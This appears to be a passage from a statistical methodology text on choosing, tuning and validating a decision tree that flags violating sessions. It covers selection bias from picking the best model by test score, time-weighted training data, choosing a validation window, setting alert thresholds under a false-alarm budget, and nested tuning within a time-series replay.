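The tree with the best score usually owes part of that score to luck. Roth measured this with 19 versions of random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees on 2,047 datasets. Picking the best of ten versions by test score gave a reported AUROC 0.040 higher, on average, than the cross-validated score of a version picked at random. The difference was positive in 92% of datasets. The average difference was 0.022 with five versions to choose from and 0.044 with all 19.

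Some of this gain is real, because a random forest may be better than a logistic regression on a given dataset. To separate real improvement from luck, Roth compared this gain with the gain from picking the best of ten random seeds, where every candidate is equally good.

| Rows in dataset | Best of ten versions | Best of ten seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 500 | +0.049 | +0.060 |
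| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

Roth concludes that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at around 2,000 rows, but only about 10% at 10,000. This split assumes that luck works the same way for seeds as for versions. The company's 12,000 sessions are not much reassurance, because the noise in its scores depends mainly on its 240 violations.

Baygin and colleagues treat a score used to make a choice as a selection criterion, and the data used to compute it remain development data. The replay's score of 12.4 is therefore a selection criterion once the company has used it to set the number of leaves at 8.

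### How far back to look

Old records affect both the fitted tree and the comparison between trees. For fitting, the company can drop them or give them less weight. With a half-life of h days, a session that is a days old gets a weight of 0.5^(a/h). At the end of the year, the options look like this:

| Training records | Equivalent number of equally weighted violations |
| --- | --- |
| All final verdicts, equal weights | 231 |
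| Half-life of 120 days | About 176 |
| Half-life of 60 days | About 111 |
| Current model only | 71 |

The best weighting depends on how much of what the tree learned from earlier models still holds, so the company can tune the weighting along with the tree size. Three weightings and five tree sizes make 15 candidates, though, so the best score is more likely to be due to chance than it would be with only five.

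For comparing trees, Han and colleagues offer a way to choose how many recent periods of validation data to average. A longer window has less noise but may include periods in which the ranking was different. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute the difference between two models' losses in every recent period.
2. For each window length, estimate the noise in the average difference.
3. Estimate the bias of each window by how far its average departs from those of shorter windows, beyond what noise would explain.
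4. Use the window with the smallest sum of estimated noise and bias, and keep the model that does better in it.

To choose among more than two models, the method runs a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. The researchers proved that the chosen window is nearly as good as the best one in hindsight, and they tested the method on two real datasets. They used the first to estimate the share of machine-learning preprints about deep learning, which changed slowly over 200 weeks. They used the second to predict apartment prices in Dubai, which changed more abruptly over 192 months.

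| Validation window | Preprints, excess error × 1,000 | Apartments, squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Chosen by the method | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The method was never the best, but each fixed window that beat it on one task did worse than it on the other. This makes the method useful to someone who doesn't know how fast the data are changing.

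The method is harder to use on the log. The proofs require independent records, and the proof for the tournament also requires that the distribution of features doesn't change. The noise bound includes a term for the largest possible loss. For one month of the company's sessions, at the confidence setting used in the experiments, this term alone is about 16 per 1,000, which is larger than any difference between the five trees. The term was set to zero in the experiments, so the results above support the method only as a rule of thumb. The company also knows when it replaced its model, so it can simply check whether the ranking since day 241 agrees with the ranking over the whole replay, and look for a reason if it doesn't.

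### Setting the alert threshold

A tree scores each session by the share of violations among the training sessions in its leaf, and the threshold determines which leaves raise an alert. These scores are too extreme, especially in small leaves, so the company should set the threshold using pre-cut-off sessions that the tree didn't learn from.

Suppose the 8-leaf tree gives these results on two months of such sessions, with 40 violations and 1,960 harmless sessions:

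| Leaves that raise an alert | Violations caught | False alarms | Loss per 1,000 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring leaf | 14 | 16 | 13.4 |
| Top two | 20 | 48 | 11.2 |
| Top three | 24 | 108 | 10.7 |
| Top four | 27 | 240 | 12.5 |

With the earlier penalties of 1 and 0.05, an alert is worthwhile if the chance of a violation exceeds 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. The third leaf, with 4 violations among 64 sessions (6.3%), is above this threshold, while the fourth is below it at 2.2%.

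Reviewers may not have time to check every alert raised at the threshold with the lowest loss. If they can handle 50 false alarms a month, the top three leaves exceed that limit with 54, so the company uses the top two and accepts a slightly higher loss. The count of 108 has a margin of about 20 either way, so the long-run rate for three leaves might be within the limit. But the company should still apply the limit, because it would become meaningless if the company stretched it whenever the result was close.

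The company should compare trees of different sizes only after choosing a separate threshold for each under the same budget. If the trees share one threshold, a tree can score worse merely because that threshold doesn't suit it.

### Tuning inside each training period

The full procedure nests a small validation inside every step of the replay:

1. Before looking at any scores, write down the candidate settings, the loss, the false-alarm budget and the refit dates.
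2. At each cut-off, take only the sessions with final verdicts and hold out the newest 60 days of them.
3. Fit every candidate on the sessions whose verdicts were final before those 60 days began.
4. Set each candidate's threshold on the 60 days under the budget, and choose the candidate with the lowest loss.
5. Refit the chosen candidate on all the final verdicts, keeping its settings and threshold.
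6. Apply it to the next two months and store the flags.
7. After the last cut-off, score the stored flags from all the test blocks.

| Cut-off | Days for fitting candidates | Violations among them | Days for choosing | Days for testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 120 | 1 to 32 | 21 | 47 to 106 | 121 to 180 |
| Day 180 | 1 to 92 | 61 | 107 to 166 | 181 to 240 |
| Day 240 | 1 to 152 | 101 | 167 to 226 | 241 to 300 |
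| Day 300 | 1 to 212 | 141 | 227 to 286 | 301 to 360 |
| Day 360 | 1 to 272 | 181 | 287 to 346 | 361 to 420 |

With five candidates, each cut-off needs six fits, so the table requires 30 fits. The first row shows the main weakness of nesting, because 21 violations are too few for choosing among trees with up to 32 leaves. The company could fix the size at 4 leaves for that cut-off or start at day 180. At later cut-offs, it could choose using two or three earlier periods instead of one, so that the choice depends less on a single set of 40 violations.

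The tree may have 4 leaves at one cut-off and 16 at another, so the replay's average loss measures the whole routine of tuning and refitting, not any single tree. If the chosen size varies widely without clearly increasing the loss, the data don't show which size is better, and the company can reasonably use the smaller one.

Refitting in step 5 adds the newest sessions but also changes the leaves, so the old threshold fits only approximately. Storing the threshold as a minimum share of violations helps. In the example, any value between 6.3% and 15.8% selects the same two leaves, so a threshold of 10% has some margin on both sides.

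On day 360, the company runs steps 2 to 5 once more and makes its final choice. It then applies the tree to months 13 and 14. If it plans to refit every month, it should also refit on day 390, with the same settings. It waits until day 434 for the last verdicts, which must include verdicts on a random sample of unflagged sessions, and then scores the stored flags once. If it dislikes the result and changes the number of leaves, those two months become development data and it needs new months for testing.

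If every session were reviewed and violations were independent, a loss near 12.4 would have a margin of error of about 3 either way. That margin is small enough to show that the tree does better than never flagging anything, which has a loss of 20, but far too large to show whether 8 leaves were better than 4.
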